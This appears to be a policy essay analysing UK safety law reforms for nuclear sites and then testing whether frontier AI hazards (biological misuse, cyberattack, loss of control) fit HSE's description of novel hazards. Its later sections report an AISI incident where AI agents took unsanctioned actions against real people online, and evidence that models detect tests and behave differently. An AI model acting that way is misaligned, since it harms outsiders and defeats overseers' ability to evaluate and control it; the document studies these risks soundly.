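The Taskforce's most detailed evidence concerns ONR's lower objective for people who live near a nuclear site, which is 0.02 millisieverts (mSv) of radiation a year in normal operation. The objective is based on R2P2, which treats a risk of death below 1 in 1 million a year as broadly acceptable. The linear no-threshold model, the international standard for estimating radiation risk, is used to convert that risk into a dose. It assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose. Each millisievert adds about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a fatal cancer, so 0.02 mSv adds about 1 in 1 million.

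| Source or limit | Dose (mSv) | Risk of fatal cancer under the model |
|---|---|---|
| ONR's lower objective for the public, per year | 0.02 | 1 in 1 million |
| One transatlantic flight | 0.08 | 1 in 250,000 |
| Recommended maximum for the public from one planned source, per year | 0.3 | 1 in 67,000 |
| Legal limit for the public, per year | 1 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Average UK exposure from all sources, per year | 2.7 | 1 in 7,400 |
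| Average exposure in Cornwall, per year | 8.3 | 1 in 2,400 |

The comparison with natural radiation is a weaker objection than it looks. Under the linear model, an extra 0.02 mSv adds the same risk in Cornwall, where natural radiation is high, as anywhere else. HSE also deliberately set the broadly acceptable boundary far below the risks of ordinary life, so its framework should produce a target far below background radiation.

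The history of the targets is more damaging. When ONR's predecessor revised its principles in 2006, it lowered the dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, although ONR acknowledges that estimates of the risk had not changed significantly. This is the ratchet the Taskforce describes, in which the regulator expects lower doses from every company once the industry has reduced them.

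Defenders of the targets say they are only there for inspectors to know when to stop. The Taskforce replied that companies design their plants to meet the targets, because ONR also describes them as reflecting "modern standards and expectations". It believed this added substantially to costs, but gave no figure in its discussion of the targets.

Brumfiel (2026) reports a bigger change in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed dropping the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", which ONR considers broadly equivalent to ALARP. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, told Brumfiel that the requirement was "a fair idea" but had in practice forced companies into increasingly stringent measures.

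All this concerns normal operation. The Taskforce wanted ONR to review every numerical target, but accepted that some reflect the potential for a major accident and the public concern that goes with it.

### Three safety cases and some fish

Three cases in the Taskforce's chapter on risk show what it had in mind, though it puts a figure on only one of them.

The first involved the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi GE submitted for assessment in Britain. Its spent fuel pool is on the operating deck, as is standard in reactors of this type. Some ONR inspectors objected, citing a 30 cm lift limit at Sizewell B as relevant good practice. The alternatives included a ramp that needed a 230-metre structure. The Taskforce considered the alternatives grossly disproportionate and thought some would have increased the risk. The regulator eventually accepted the original design, after the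 dispute had taken significant time and money.

Inspectors had also cited Sizewell B when they asked for a non-computerised back-up on the EPR, but they could then point to another EPR that had one. In this case, their precedent came from a fundamentally different design. HSE's definition already requires good practice to fit the case, so the company had a good answer under the existing rules, and it eventually won.

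The same reactor's designers added fine filters to the ventilation of two areas that handle fuel and radioactive waste. The Taskforce called the filters expensive and put their benefit at one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If the Taskforce meant the public limit of 1 mSv a year, the filters spared each person at most 0.0001 mSv a year, which lowers the annual risk of death by about 1 in 200 million. If 100,000 people each received that benefit for 60 years, the filters would prevent 0.03 deaths, worth £60,000 at £2m per death. This is probably an overestimate, because the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), which sets the principles behind most national rules, warns against adding up very small doses to predict deaths.

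At such low risks, a duty holder is excused from a measure if its proportion factor is above 1 or 2. On these assumptions, the law would not have required any filter that cost more than about £120,000. The designers may well have wasted money, but the gross disproportion test did not require them to spend it.

The only safety example with a monetary figure comes from the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads. It saved about £94m and nine months by persuading regulators to accept proportionate earthquake protection for a new facility. The Taskforce does not give the project's total cost or the amount of risk that the omitted controls would have removed, so nobody can calculate the proportion factor for those controls. The establishment also made this saving under existing law.

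These cases support the complaint about culture better than they support a change in the legal test. They are also hard to check because the Taskforce did not publish references for its case studies, partly so that people would speak openly. The inspectors involved might describe the same events differently.

A more striking example comes from Hinkley Point C's planning and environmental approvals, not from ALARP, so it is not evidence about the duty to protect people. Carbonez (2026), in *Britain Rethinks Its Nature Protections to Unlock Nuclear Development*, reports that three measures to protect fish at the plant will cost more than $926m. One of them, a network of underwater speakers, should save fewer than one salmon a year, along with six river lampreys and a few hundred other fish.

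### Recommendations 6 and 7

Recommendation 6 was that the government, not the regulators, should define what level of risk is tolerable for nuclear activities. The government should take account of the modern state of the sector and of society's demand for energy, decommissioning and defence, and review the definition periodically. It should also direct ONR and the Environment Agency to treat risks at or below broadly acceptable levels as ALARP, unless there were "strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". The Taskforce set a deadline of June 2026.

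This would largely settle where the duty ends, because the regulator would start by presuming that the company had done enough if the risk was below the broadly acceptable level.

Recommendation 7 asked the regulators to review their numerical targets immediately, and to align them with the government's definitions and with international levels. They should also make their guidance less prescriptive, in three ways:

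- restore ONR's principles and technical guides to their role as guidance for inspectors;
- make the guides consistent, with more emphasis on safety principles than on particular ways of meeting them;
- expect duty holders, not regulators, to identify relevant good practice, including practice from other high-hazard industries.

Regulators could still challenge a company's choice of good practice, but the challenge should be proportionate to the risk and to the relevance of the practice. These are sensible answers to the problem of designers who treat guidance as a checklist. They would help less with a truly new design, because other industries may not have relevant practice either.

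### Replacing gross disproportion

Recommendation 8 would change the test itself. The Taskforce proposed secondary legislation under section 50 of the 1974 Act, so that the question would be whether a measure is proportionate and not whether it is grossly disproportionate. Six considerations would decide the answer:

1. the nature of the hazard;
2. how likely it is to occur;
3. how severe the harm could be, and how many people it could foreseeably affect;
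4. the cost, time and difficulty of the measure;
5. any relevant policy guidance from the Secretary of State or the regulator;
6. whether the measure might prevent or restrict a desirable activity.

HSE would then update R2P2 to match and to "err on the side of proportionality".

The test came from the law firm Burges Salmon. In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, Nail (2025) describes it as "substantively identical" to one the firm had proposed to the Taskforce. Nail presents the test as a way of giving effect to Lord Mance's critical remark about gross disproportion in *Baker*. The Taskforce found the case law inconsistent and reported that people disagree about whether the remark is binding. It also noted that other countries do not use gross disproportion, and that the ICRP refers only to "proportionate" decisions.

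The first four considerations are familiar, since courts already weigh likelihood, severity and cost. The last two would give ministers and companies new arguments. A minister could influence the result by issuing policy guidance, and a company could argue that a precaution would delay or limit something useful, such as a power station.

The recommendation does not include a number. The simplest reading is that a measure would no longer be compulsory if it cost more than the harm it prevents. Suppose four measures would each prevent 0.05 expected deaths, worth £100,000, but differ in cost:

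| Cost | Proportion factor | Now, near the upper limit of tolerable risk (threshold 10) | Now, near broadly acceptable risk (threshold 1) | Simple proportionality (threshold 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £80,000 | 0.8 | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| £300,000 | 3 | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |
| £900,000 | 9 | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |
| £1.5m | 15 | Optional | Optional | Optional |

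The reform would remove the obligation to adopt the £300,000 and £900,000 measures, but only where people already face a high risk. It would change nothing near the broadly acceptable level. The Taskforce says that nuclear practice uses a factor of 10 at ONR's upper levels and 1 at its lower objectives. A new reactor designed to come close to the lower objectives would therefore gain little, and the reform would mainly affect older plant with higher risks. The effect could be smaller still if courts interpreted "proportionate" as requiring greater sacrifices when the risk is high, which the six considerations would allow.

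### Why the test favours safety

HSE weights the test towards safety partly because estimates of risk are so uncertain. Suppose the operator's estimate of the accident's frequency is equally likely to be correct, ten times too high or ten times too low. The benefit of the £300,000 measure is then £100,000, £10,000 or £1m, which averages £370,000. The measure is worth its cost on average, but a simple proportionality test would let the operator leave it out, because the operator's estimate puts the benefit at only £100,000.

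With this degree of uncertainty, the arithmetic justifies a threshold of 3.7. A threshold of 10 would require greater uncertainty or another justification, such as fairness to people who already bear a high risk.

But if the operator has already used pessimistic figures, the weighting counts the same caution twice. This is a real danger in the nuclear industry, where, according to the Taskforce, much safety case work rests on risk-averse assumptions about what regulators want. An operator that calculated a realistic average would need less weighting, but few do, because most ALARP assessments in the sector are qualitative. The Taskforce wants companies to use cost-benefit analysis more widely and regulators to be ready to base decisions on it.

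HSE takes its precautionary approach when nobody can estimate likelihood. Recommendation 8 lists likelihood as a consideration but contains no rule for such cases, so it leaves the hardest decisions about new technology much as they were.

The Taskforce's best argument on the other side is that caution can cause harm. It estimated that one reactor at Hinkley Point C could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas, and burning gas also damages people's health. A safety measure that delays a reactor by a year therefore causes harm that the operator's calculation leaves out. The Taskforce accepted that regulators cannot take this harm into account in individual decisions, and wanted the government to do so when it defines tolerable risk. R2P2 also leaves such questions to the government.

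Opponents doubted the Taskforce's work from the start. A *New Civil Engineer* article reproduced in Salisbury CND's *Paul Dorfman on Bonfire of Red Tape* reports that 25 civil society groups had warned after the interim report that its proposals "lacked credibility and rigour". The article also describes three of the Taskforce's five members as proponents of the nuclear industry. That is a reason to want the evidence behind the case studies, though it does not make the members wrong.

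### What the government accepted

The UK government accepted all 47 of the Taskforce's recommendations in principle at the November 2025 Budget and published its plans, *Building our nuclear nation*, on 13 March 2026. Prime Minister Keir Starmer complained of "pointless gold-plating", as quoted in the British Safety Council's *A new path for nuclear*, but the plans were more cautious than the Taskforce's recommendations on the definition of risk and the legal test.

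The government did not issue the direction sought in recommendation 6. It promised an independent expert panel that would report by June 2026 and consider, among other things, whether such a direction would be appropriate. The panel would compare ONR's approach with those of foreign nuclear regulators and of British regulators in other high-hazard sectors. It would also examine whether R2P2 adequately balances the risks and benefits of nuclear technology, and whether ONR should derive numerical targets from it.

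The government called the 0.02 mSv target "overly conservative", but ruled out changing the linear no-threshold model, the legal dose limits or the boundaries in HSE's framework. The model and HSE's boundary together produce exactly 0.02 mSv, so to justify a higher target, the panel would have to recommend that ONR stop deriving the target from them.

In response to recommendation 8, the government planned to define gross disproportion through regulations under section 15 of the 1974 Act, not section 50. It promised to consult industry and trade unions by summer 2026 and intended to finalise any changes by the end of the year. As energy minister, Shanks (2026) told Parliament in *Government Response to the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that the change would not reduce protections for workers or the public.

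That promise is hard to reconcile with a weaker test. If an operator no longer has to install the £300,000 measure, the people near its plant lose some protection, unless the operator spends the money on something more effective. If the definition keeps every measure that is compulsory now, it may make the law clearer but will save little money.

The government also plans to let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth in its work, which ONR has said it currently has no authority to do. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* asks whether the drive for proportionality will cause tension between the government and ONR.

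### The position in December 2026

Wangmo reported on 30 September that the Centre for British Progress had found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. The definitions of risk were still overdue then, and it is unclear whether the expert panel has reported since. A separate panel that oversees the whole programme has met, according to ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026), but its job is to hold government, regulators and industry to their promises, not to define tolerable risk.

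The delay complicates ONR's revision of its Safety Assessment Principles, which it last revised substantially in 2014. The revision covers some of the disputed dose targets as well as software reliability, structural integrity and earthquakes. The Nuclear Industry Association said in July that the panel's findings would directly inform the revision. But ONR's consultation closed on 18 September, so people probably had to comment without knowing the government's final definitions. ONR is due to publish the new principles in December, and may have to revise them again if the definitions arrive later.

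ONR has moved faster on matters within its own control. It announced a team to correct misunderstandings about relevant good practice through workshops for inspectors and companies, in *Government regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026). This suggests that ONR accepts part of the Taskforce's criticism. It has since published its September policy on good practice and, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026), revised guidance on safety cases. ONR insists that the new policy does not lower standards.

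It is also unclear whether the government has consulted on gross disproportion. The existing test continues to apply at nuclear sites until new regulations take effect. *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) reported on 21 November that the government still aimed to complete the overhaul by the end of 2027.

### Chemical and offshore sites

None of these reforms changes what HSE can require of a refinery, a chemical works or an oil platform. The government told the expert panel not to consider changing HSE's tolerability framework or its numerical boundaries, because regulators rely on them in other sectors. It said the new definition of gross disproportion would help employers in the nuclear industry, and ONR's principles apply only to sites ONR regulates. HSE's review of its ALARP guidance could affect chemical and offshore operators, but it is separate from these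 reforms.

The legal change is the most likely to affect other industries. Nail expected recommendation 8 to have important consequences "well beyond the nuclear industry", although that was before the government described it as a nuclear measure. The 1974 Act uses the same words for every employer, so if the regulations cover only nuclear sites, "reasonably practicable" could mean one thing at a nuclear power station and another at the chemical works next door, even if both store the same toxic gas. A chemical company prosecuted for leaving out a costly safeguard might then argue that the nuclear definition shows what Parliament always meant. A court would not have to agree, particularly if the regulations were expressly limited to one industry.

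## Does frontier AI fit the description of a novel hazard?

HSE's triggers do not name any technology, so they can be tested on an industry that HSE did not have in mind. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They are trained on large amounts of data and can write software, answer scientific questions and operate other programs. The hazards that best match HSE's concerns are that people might use a model to make biological or chemical weapons or to attack computer systems, and that humans might lose control of AI systems.

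Help with biological weapons fits HSE's description best. The fit is clear for cyberattacks only if the 2003 guidance is read broadly. There is no settled good practice for loss of control, but experts disagree about whether such an accident is credible.

### Harm to many people in one event

An infectious pathogen could kill far more than the 50 people in R2P2's criterion for a major industrial activity, because an infection can keep spreading, while a cloud of toxic gas eventually disperses. A chemical weapon is closer to the accidents HSE already deals with, because it harms the people near it.

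HSE defines a high hazard by the size of the event, not the number of steps that lead to it. The hazard therefore qualifies even though an AI model would not release anything itself and someone would have to obtain the materials, make the weapon and use it. Whether the law would hold a developer responsible for a criminal's act is a separate question.

Cyberattacks fit HSE's definition less clearly, because many steal data or money, which can ruin a company without injuring anyone. To fit, an attack would have to disable something that keeps people alive or contains a danger, such as a hospital, a power grid or the control system of a chemical works. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, lists critical infrastructure among the targets that AI could help people attack. The number of people harmed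 would depend mostly on the target. A chemical works with a hard-wired shutdown system would be much safer than one that relied entirely on networked computers.

An attacker with enough automated help could also exploit a single flaw at hundreds of sites in the same week. Organisations that run the same program share its flaws, just as the four identical channels at Sizewell B would share any flaw.

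Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this could lead to human extinction. Others consider such outcomes implausible because they expect AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The law is concerned with reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, so loss of control falls within it only if the scenario is credible. If so, it is the largest hazard HSE's definition could cover.

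### What is known about biological and chemical misuse

Making a weapon takes expertise as well as materials, and a model can supply some of the expertise. In one study cited by Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at finding faults in virology laboratory procedures. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments.

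The effect on people without training matters more. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. A feasible procedure is still far from a weapon, and some experts argue that buying equipment, obtaining controlled materials and doing difficult laboratory work remain serious obstacles for novices.

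Trials of how much AI helps have given mixed results. Bengio and colleagues describe early trials that found little or no effect, but these had few participants and quickly became outdated as models improved. A later trial found that models without the relevant safeguards helped substantially. Researchers cannot lawfully test weapon-making itself, so they use harmless tasks that require similar skills. They can therefore measure whether a model makes people more capable, but not how often someone would try to make a weapon or how often they would succeed.

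Developers have already had to act without that information. In 2025, OpenAI applied extra safeguards to GPT-5-Thinking as a precaution, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the relevant level of danger. Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold. This is close to HSE's precautionary approach, in which uncertainty counts against the duty holder.

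HSE also asks how much risk remains once good practice is in place. Suppose an AI-assisted epidemic would kill 1 person in 100. To keep each person's risk of death from it below 1 in 1 million a year, the probability of the epidemic would have to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. The published trials cannot show whether it is that low. A developer therefore could not stop at good practice on the ground that the remaining risk was broadly acceptable.

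### What is known about cyberattack

Cyber capability is easier to measure, because evaluators can build a simulated network and let a model attack it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two OpenAI models had solved a much harder simulation, Zero Energy (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). It has stronger security, and AISI had not deliberately planted a way in.

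Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are strong evidence that the model has this ability under those conditions, because a model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed every time in only about 3% of such runs.

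However, the test conditions favoured the model. AISI had switched off the safeguards that apply in public use, no security team was defending the network, and an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. The result therefore does not show how often the same model would succeed against a well-defended company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still responded to the result by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

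Models are also improving quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models improved faster than either trend. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, task length would grow about sixfold in a year. AISI warns that the trend is not a prediction, and its test suite contains only six tasks of eight hours or more.

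That pace matters for one of HSE's triggers, that good practice may be out of date. Reviewing a COMAH safety report every five years suits petrol tanks, which change little in that time, but a developer that tested a cyber safeguard a year ago may have tested it on a much weaker model.

Ordinary cyberattacks happen constantly and there is plenty of information about them, but it is harder to tell how much AI adds to them. Bengio and colleagues note that an increase in recorded attacks could reflect AI assistance or just better detection. As of December 2025, nobody had reported a real-world attack that AI carried out from start to finish. The likelihood of an attack that kills many people is even more uncertain, because it also depends on the target's physical defences.

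### What is known about loss of control

Bengio and colleagues identify three conditions for loss of control. An AI system must have the abilities to undermine human control, it must tend to use them that way, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Based on evidence up to December 2025, they judged that current systems lacked these abilities but were improving in relevant areas.

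An incident in July 2026 provided some evidence about the second condition. AISI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, on a cybersecurity exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the 122 runs took unsanctioned action on the live internet directed at real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting harm, but said the severity was greater than it had anticipated. In several cases, human vigilance rather than a technical barrier prevented a worse outcome.

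The incident shows that an agent can pursue an ordinary goal by harmful means that nobody asked for. It was not loss of control in the sense that Bengio and colleagues use, because AISI contained it within about an hour of discovering it. The figure of 10 out of 122 does not give the likelihood of such behaviour in ordinary use, because AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

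Bengio and colleagues report that AI models can sometimes identify a test and behave differently in it, which a valve cannot do. A model might therefore pass a safety test and still behave dangerously in use. Developers cannot make up for this by inspecting the program, as Nuclear Electric inspected the one for Sizewell B, because researchers often cannot trace how a model gets from a particular input to an output.

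*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026) included methods for assessing loss-of-control risk among its priorities. In R2P2's terms, biological misuse is mostly a case of uncertainty, whereas loss of control is closer to ignorance, because researchers may not yet have identified all the ways it could happen.

### What would count as good practice

A duty holder can rely on good practice only if some exists. Under paragraph 3.9 of its 2003 guidance, HSE recognises a standard as good practice only if it balances risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it and puts removing hazards ahead of relying on procedures. The standard must also define when it applies and be specific enough for people to follow.

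Frontier AI has four main candidates for good practice. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act, with a chapter on safety and security. More than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025. Many developers have also published their own safety frameworks. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission have issued two relevant standards, ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management and ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.

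| Candidate | Weighs risk against sacrifice? | Prefers removing the hazard? | Defines its scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Each developer sets and justifies its own criteria for accepting a risk | Lists filtering of training data among other measures, without ranking them | Yes: the most capable models, and named risks that include all three hazards |
| Developers' frameworks | Usually not; dangerous capabilities trigger safeguards | Mostly filters, access controls and security, though some provide for halting development | Yes, but the scope differs between companies |
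| ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 | Leave the balance to the organisation | No fixed order | Broadly, but written mainly for AI with a narrow purpose |
| NIST framework | Asks about costs and benefits but sets no test | No fixed order | Any AI system, with separate profiles for particular uses |

The EU code comes closest on scope, because it was written for these models and these risks. The ISO/IEC standards are the furthest away. ISO and IEC developed them largely before general-purpose AI emerged, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). A company that uses AI to sort job applications can describe what the system is for and who will use it, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list all its uses. The paper also describes methods for anticipating the misuse of such models as immature.

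The standards also define risk differently from HSE. ISO 31000, the general standard whose structure ISO/IEC 23894 follows, defines risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas HSE is concerned with harm to people. An organisation could follow ISO 31000 carefully and still give most of its attention to its finances. ISO/IEC Guide 51 is closer to HSE because it defines risk by the probability and severity of harm and puts safe design ahead of guards and warnings. But the guide is meant for people who write safety standards and does not specify controls for AI.

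### Thresholds without a duty to do more

Developers' frameworks are the most concrete of the candidates. Most consist of "if-then" commitments, in which the company will apply specified safeguards if tests show that a model can do something dangerous. For example, the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework called for safeguards and security controls at "High" capability, and for halting development at "Critical" capability until the safeguards met a stricter standard. Under Meta's framework, the company would not release a model in its "High" category.

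A capability threshold works rather like the quantity of a substance that brings a site under COMAH. It identifies the models that need more attention. But once a site crosses the COMAH threshold, its operator must show that it has taken all measures necessary, whereas under a typical if-then commitment, the developer applies the safeguards for that level and may then proceed without considering what else it could reasonably do. In HSE's terms, the frameworks have something like an upper limit of tolerability but no duty to keep reducing risks below it.

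Some companies judge a new model by its "marginal risk", meaning how much it adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. This is a fair way to measure the effect of one release but a poor way to limit total risk. Suppose each new model raises the annual chance of a disaster by 5%, and every developer considers 5% acceptable. After 15 releases the chance has doubled, although no company has exceeded its limit. HSE avoids a similar problem at chemical sites by adding up the risk from all the accidents that a single major activity could cause.

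The frameworks also differ in their thresholds, the risks they cover and how often companies test their models. These differences make it hard to treat the frameworks as established practice across the industry, which HSE expects of good practice that isn't in a common standard. A single company's framework is closer to what HSE calls "best practice". Ziosi and colleagues go further and argue that emerging safety practices for frontier AI "are often misaligned with, or may undermine, established risk management frameworks".

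### Removing the hazard from a model

None of the AI-specific candidates ranks its measures as HSE would, but such a ranking is possible. For biological misuse, leaving dangerous material out of the training data is the nearest equivalent to storing a smaller quantity of toxic gas on site. Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that this can prevent a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. A filter that blocks dangerous questions and answers is more like an automatic shut-off valve, because the knowledge remains in the model. Terms of use that forbid making weapons are a procedural control and depend on the user's cooperation.

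The difference is greatest for open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical values that make the model work. Anyone can then run the model privately, where the developer can't monitor it, and the developer cannot recall it. Safeguards such as filters are also easier to remove, but it is harder to add knowledge that the model never acquired. Open-weight models also affect developers that keep their models private, because others may soon publish something similar. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber capability. AISI later found a smaller gap, though it cautioned that open-weight models might not match the most recent advances as quickly.

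Removing the hazard is much harder for cyberattacks. Attackers exploit the same flaws that security engineers look for and fix, so a model that couldn't find them would be less useful for defence. Developers therefore have to rely more on controlling who can use the model and on detecting misuse.

To guard against loss of control, the developer can limit a system's access and permissions. For example, an agent without internet access cannot contact strangers online. After its incident, AISI decided that its evaluators would have to justify internet access instead of having it by default. Some researchers are trying to build systems that can make predictions but do not pursue goals, which would be a more fundamental solution. If they succeed, it would be like replacing a toxic substance with a harmless one, but this work is still at the research stage.

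None of the candidates is complete by the standard of paragraph 3.9, and there is no sign that HSE has recognised any of them. They are still a useful starting point for a developer looking for further measures.

### The case that these hazards are not new

One objection is that biosecurity and computer security already have good practice. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, laboratories control access to pathogens, and health agencies watch for outbreaks. Organisations can protect their networks with established precautions. AI seems mainly to have made existing methods of cyberattack faster or more common, and Bengio and colleagues found little sign of new kinds. AISI also credited standard good practice, human judgement and caution about AI-generated code with preventing the worst outcomes of its incident.

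This objection is right about the hazards, but it leaves out the developer's own precautions. DNA screening is a precaution for the company that sells DNA. It lowers the overall risk, and a developer could fairly account for it when estimating the benefit of another safeguard. But it does not help the developer decide what to leave out of its training data, which questions to block or when to delay a release. HSE made a similar point about chemical sites in the HID circular, where good practice can exist and still be too narrow.

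Another objection is that engineers already know how to assess complicated software. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) proposes using quantitative risk assessment to decide whether complex models, including neural networks, are suitable for safety-critical work. The assessment compares the benefits of using a model with the expected harm from incorrect or misused results. This suits a model with a defined job, such as helping an engineer decide when to inspect a structure, because the engineer can work out what would happen if the model were wrong. It suits a general-purpose model much less well, because the developer does not know what people will use it for.

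*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies established safety assurance to frontier AI more directly. It acknowledges that the severity of an existential catastrophe appears to be infinite, so multiplying it by even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk. It suggests that the ALARP principle eases this problem.

ALARP does not solve the problem by itself. By HSE's arithmetic, which values each prevented death at £2.5m, preventing the deaths of 8 billion people is worth £20,000 trillion. A safety measure that reduced the chance of extinction by one in a billion would therefore be worth £20m, and with a disproportion factor of 10, a developer might have to spend up to £200m on it. But nobody can measure a change that small, so almost any safety measure could be made to look compulsory. HSE handles this kind of difficulty by limiting the assessment to credible scenarios, then asking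 which measures are reasonable on engineering grounds.

A good method of assessment is different from good practice. HSE has had a method for working from first principles for decades, and it uses that method when no standard settles the question. If safety assurance works for frontier AI, that is a reason to think developers could justify their decisions properly, but it does not show that they could cite a standard instead.

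The broadest objection is that AI is a normal technology, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to change society over decades because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They think people can keep control of it without treating it as a new kind of intelligence. They argue that society should concentrate on becoming more resilient and be wary of drastic measures based on speculative dangers.

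But HSE's test does not depend on whether a technology is revolutionary. Petrol storage before Buncefield and the corroding offshore caisson were normal, yet both needed more than the usual precautions. Someone could accept almost everything in the "normal technology" view and still think a developer should look for further measures against biological misuse.

Sceptics have a stronger objection to treating loss of control as a present hazard. Oil & Gas UK's guidance excludes hypothetical hazards, and sceptics can reasonably say that the extreme scenarios have been hypothetical so far. AISI's incident only weakens that argument, because it is evidence of unsanctioned behaviour but not of an AI system that people could not stop.

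If the sceptics are right, frontier AI should need special treatment less and less over time, as happened with safety computers in the process industries. This assumes that the models do not change faster than people can learn from them.

### The three hazards under paragraph 3.7

The answer for each hazard depends partly on how one reads paragraph 3.7. A narrow reading requires both the potential to harm many people in one event and a gap in good practice. A broad reading treats those two conditions as an example, so a high level of risk or complexity can be enough.

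| Hazard | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | Fits | Fits |
| Cyberattack | Fits only where an attack could credibly cause a physical disaster | Fits |
| Loss of control | Fits only if the accident is credible | Fits for highly autonomous systems, because of their complexity |

Biological misuse fits the description on either reading. The potential harm is very large, the mechanism is plausible, and existing standards do not settle what a developer should do. This conclusion applies only to models that give meaningful help with such misuse, so a developer could avoid it by showing that its model does not. Chemical misuse also fits, but the case is weaker because the likely number of victims is smaller and evaluators have studied it less.

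For cyberattack, the answer usually depends on which reading is used. Good practice has a real gap, since no common standard covers how to release a model that can break into a well-secured network. But the harm to people depends on the attacker's target and how well its owner has protected it, so an inspector using the narrow reading would need a credible account of how an attack could kill or injure many people. Under the broad reading, the speed of improvement and the difficulty of predicting misuse would probably be enough to make it a novel hazard.

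Loss of control has the widest gap in good practice of the three, and the main dispute is about the facts. The evidence meets the HID circular's standard of a "plausible causal hypothesis", which is enough to expect developers of highly autonomous systems to look for further measures, such as tighter limits on access and better monitoring. But it is too limited to estimate the benefit of any such measure, so a developer could not use calculation alone to justify either adopting a very expensive one or leaving it out.

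Paragraph 3.12 makes good practice only a starting point for new plant, and HSE also applies that rule to new "situations". If a new model counts as a new situation, its developer would have to look for further measures against all three hazards before releasing it, whichever reading of paragraph 3.7 is correct.

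## Could HSE's law and method be applied to frontier AI developers?

HSE does not regulate frontier AI models, and no British court appears to have decided whether the 1974 Act covers the risks they pose to the public. Section 3 is broad enough for a prosecutor to argue that it does, at least against a developer that works in Britain. HSE's method is easier to apply to AI developers than its law. A developer could follow the five steps for choosing further measures, but in the last step the proportion factor could take almost any value.

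### The reach of the 1974 Act

Section 3 applies to every employer, whatever its industry. Training a model and selling access to it are the core business of a company such as OpenAI, so both are very probably part of its "undertaking". *R v Mara* (1987) supports this. A cleaning company left its machines in a shop and let the shop's staff use them, and a defective cable electrocuted a member of staff. The Court of Appeal held that making the machines available was part of how the company conducted its undertaking.

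The duty could also apply before release, because "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger. For example, someone might steal a dangerous model, or the developer's own agents might act against outsiders during testing.

It is harder to say whether a developer "exposes" people to a risk when someone else chooses to harm them. Section 3 has no exception for crime. A company that kept toxic gas in an unlocked shed would expose its neighbours to a risk, even though a thief would have to release the gas. But a court would be unlikely to blame a shop for a stabbing because it sold the kitchen knife. *Mara* does not settle the question, because the machine was faulty and its user meant no harm.

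A model that runs on the developer's own servers is more like the gas, because the developer can refuse a request or close an account. A developer gives up that control when it publishes a model's weights, so a prosecutor would have to challenge the decision to publish. If a developer lost control of its own system, there might be no criminal to blame, but the prosecutor would have to persuade a jury that the danger was real.

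Foreseeability is a smaller obstacle for misuse, because developers have written about the risk themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place" (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic would find it hard to convince a jury that it had not foreseen the danger. Under section 40, it would then have to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

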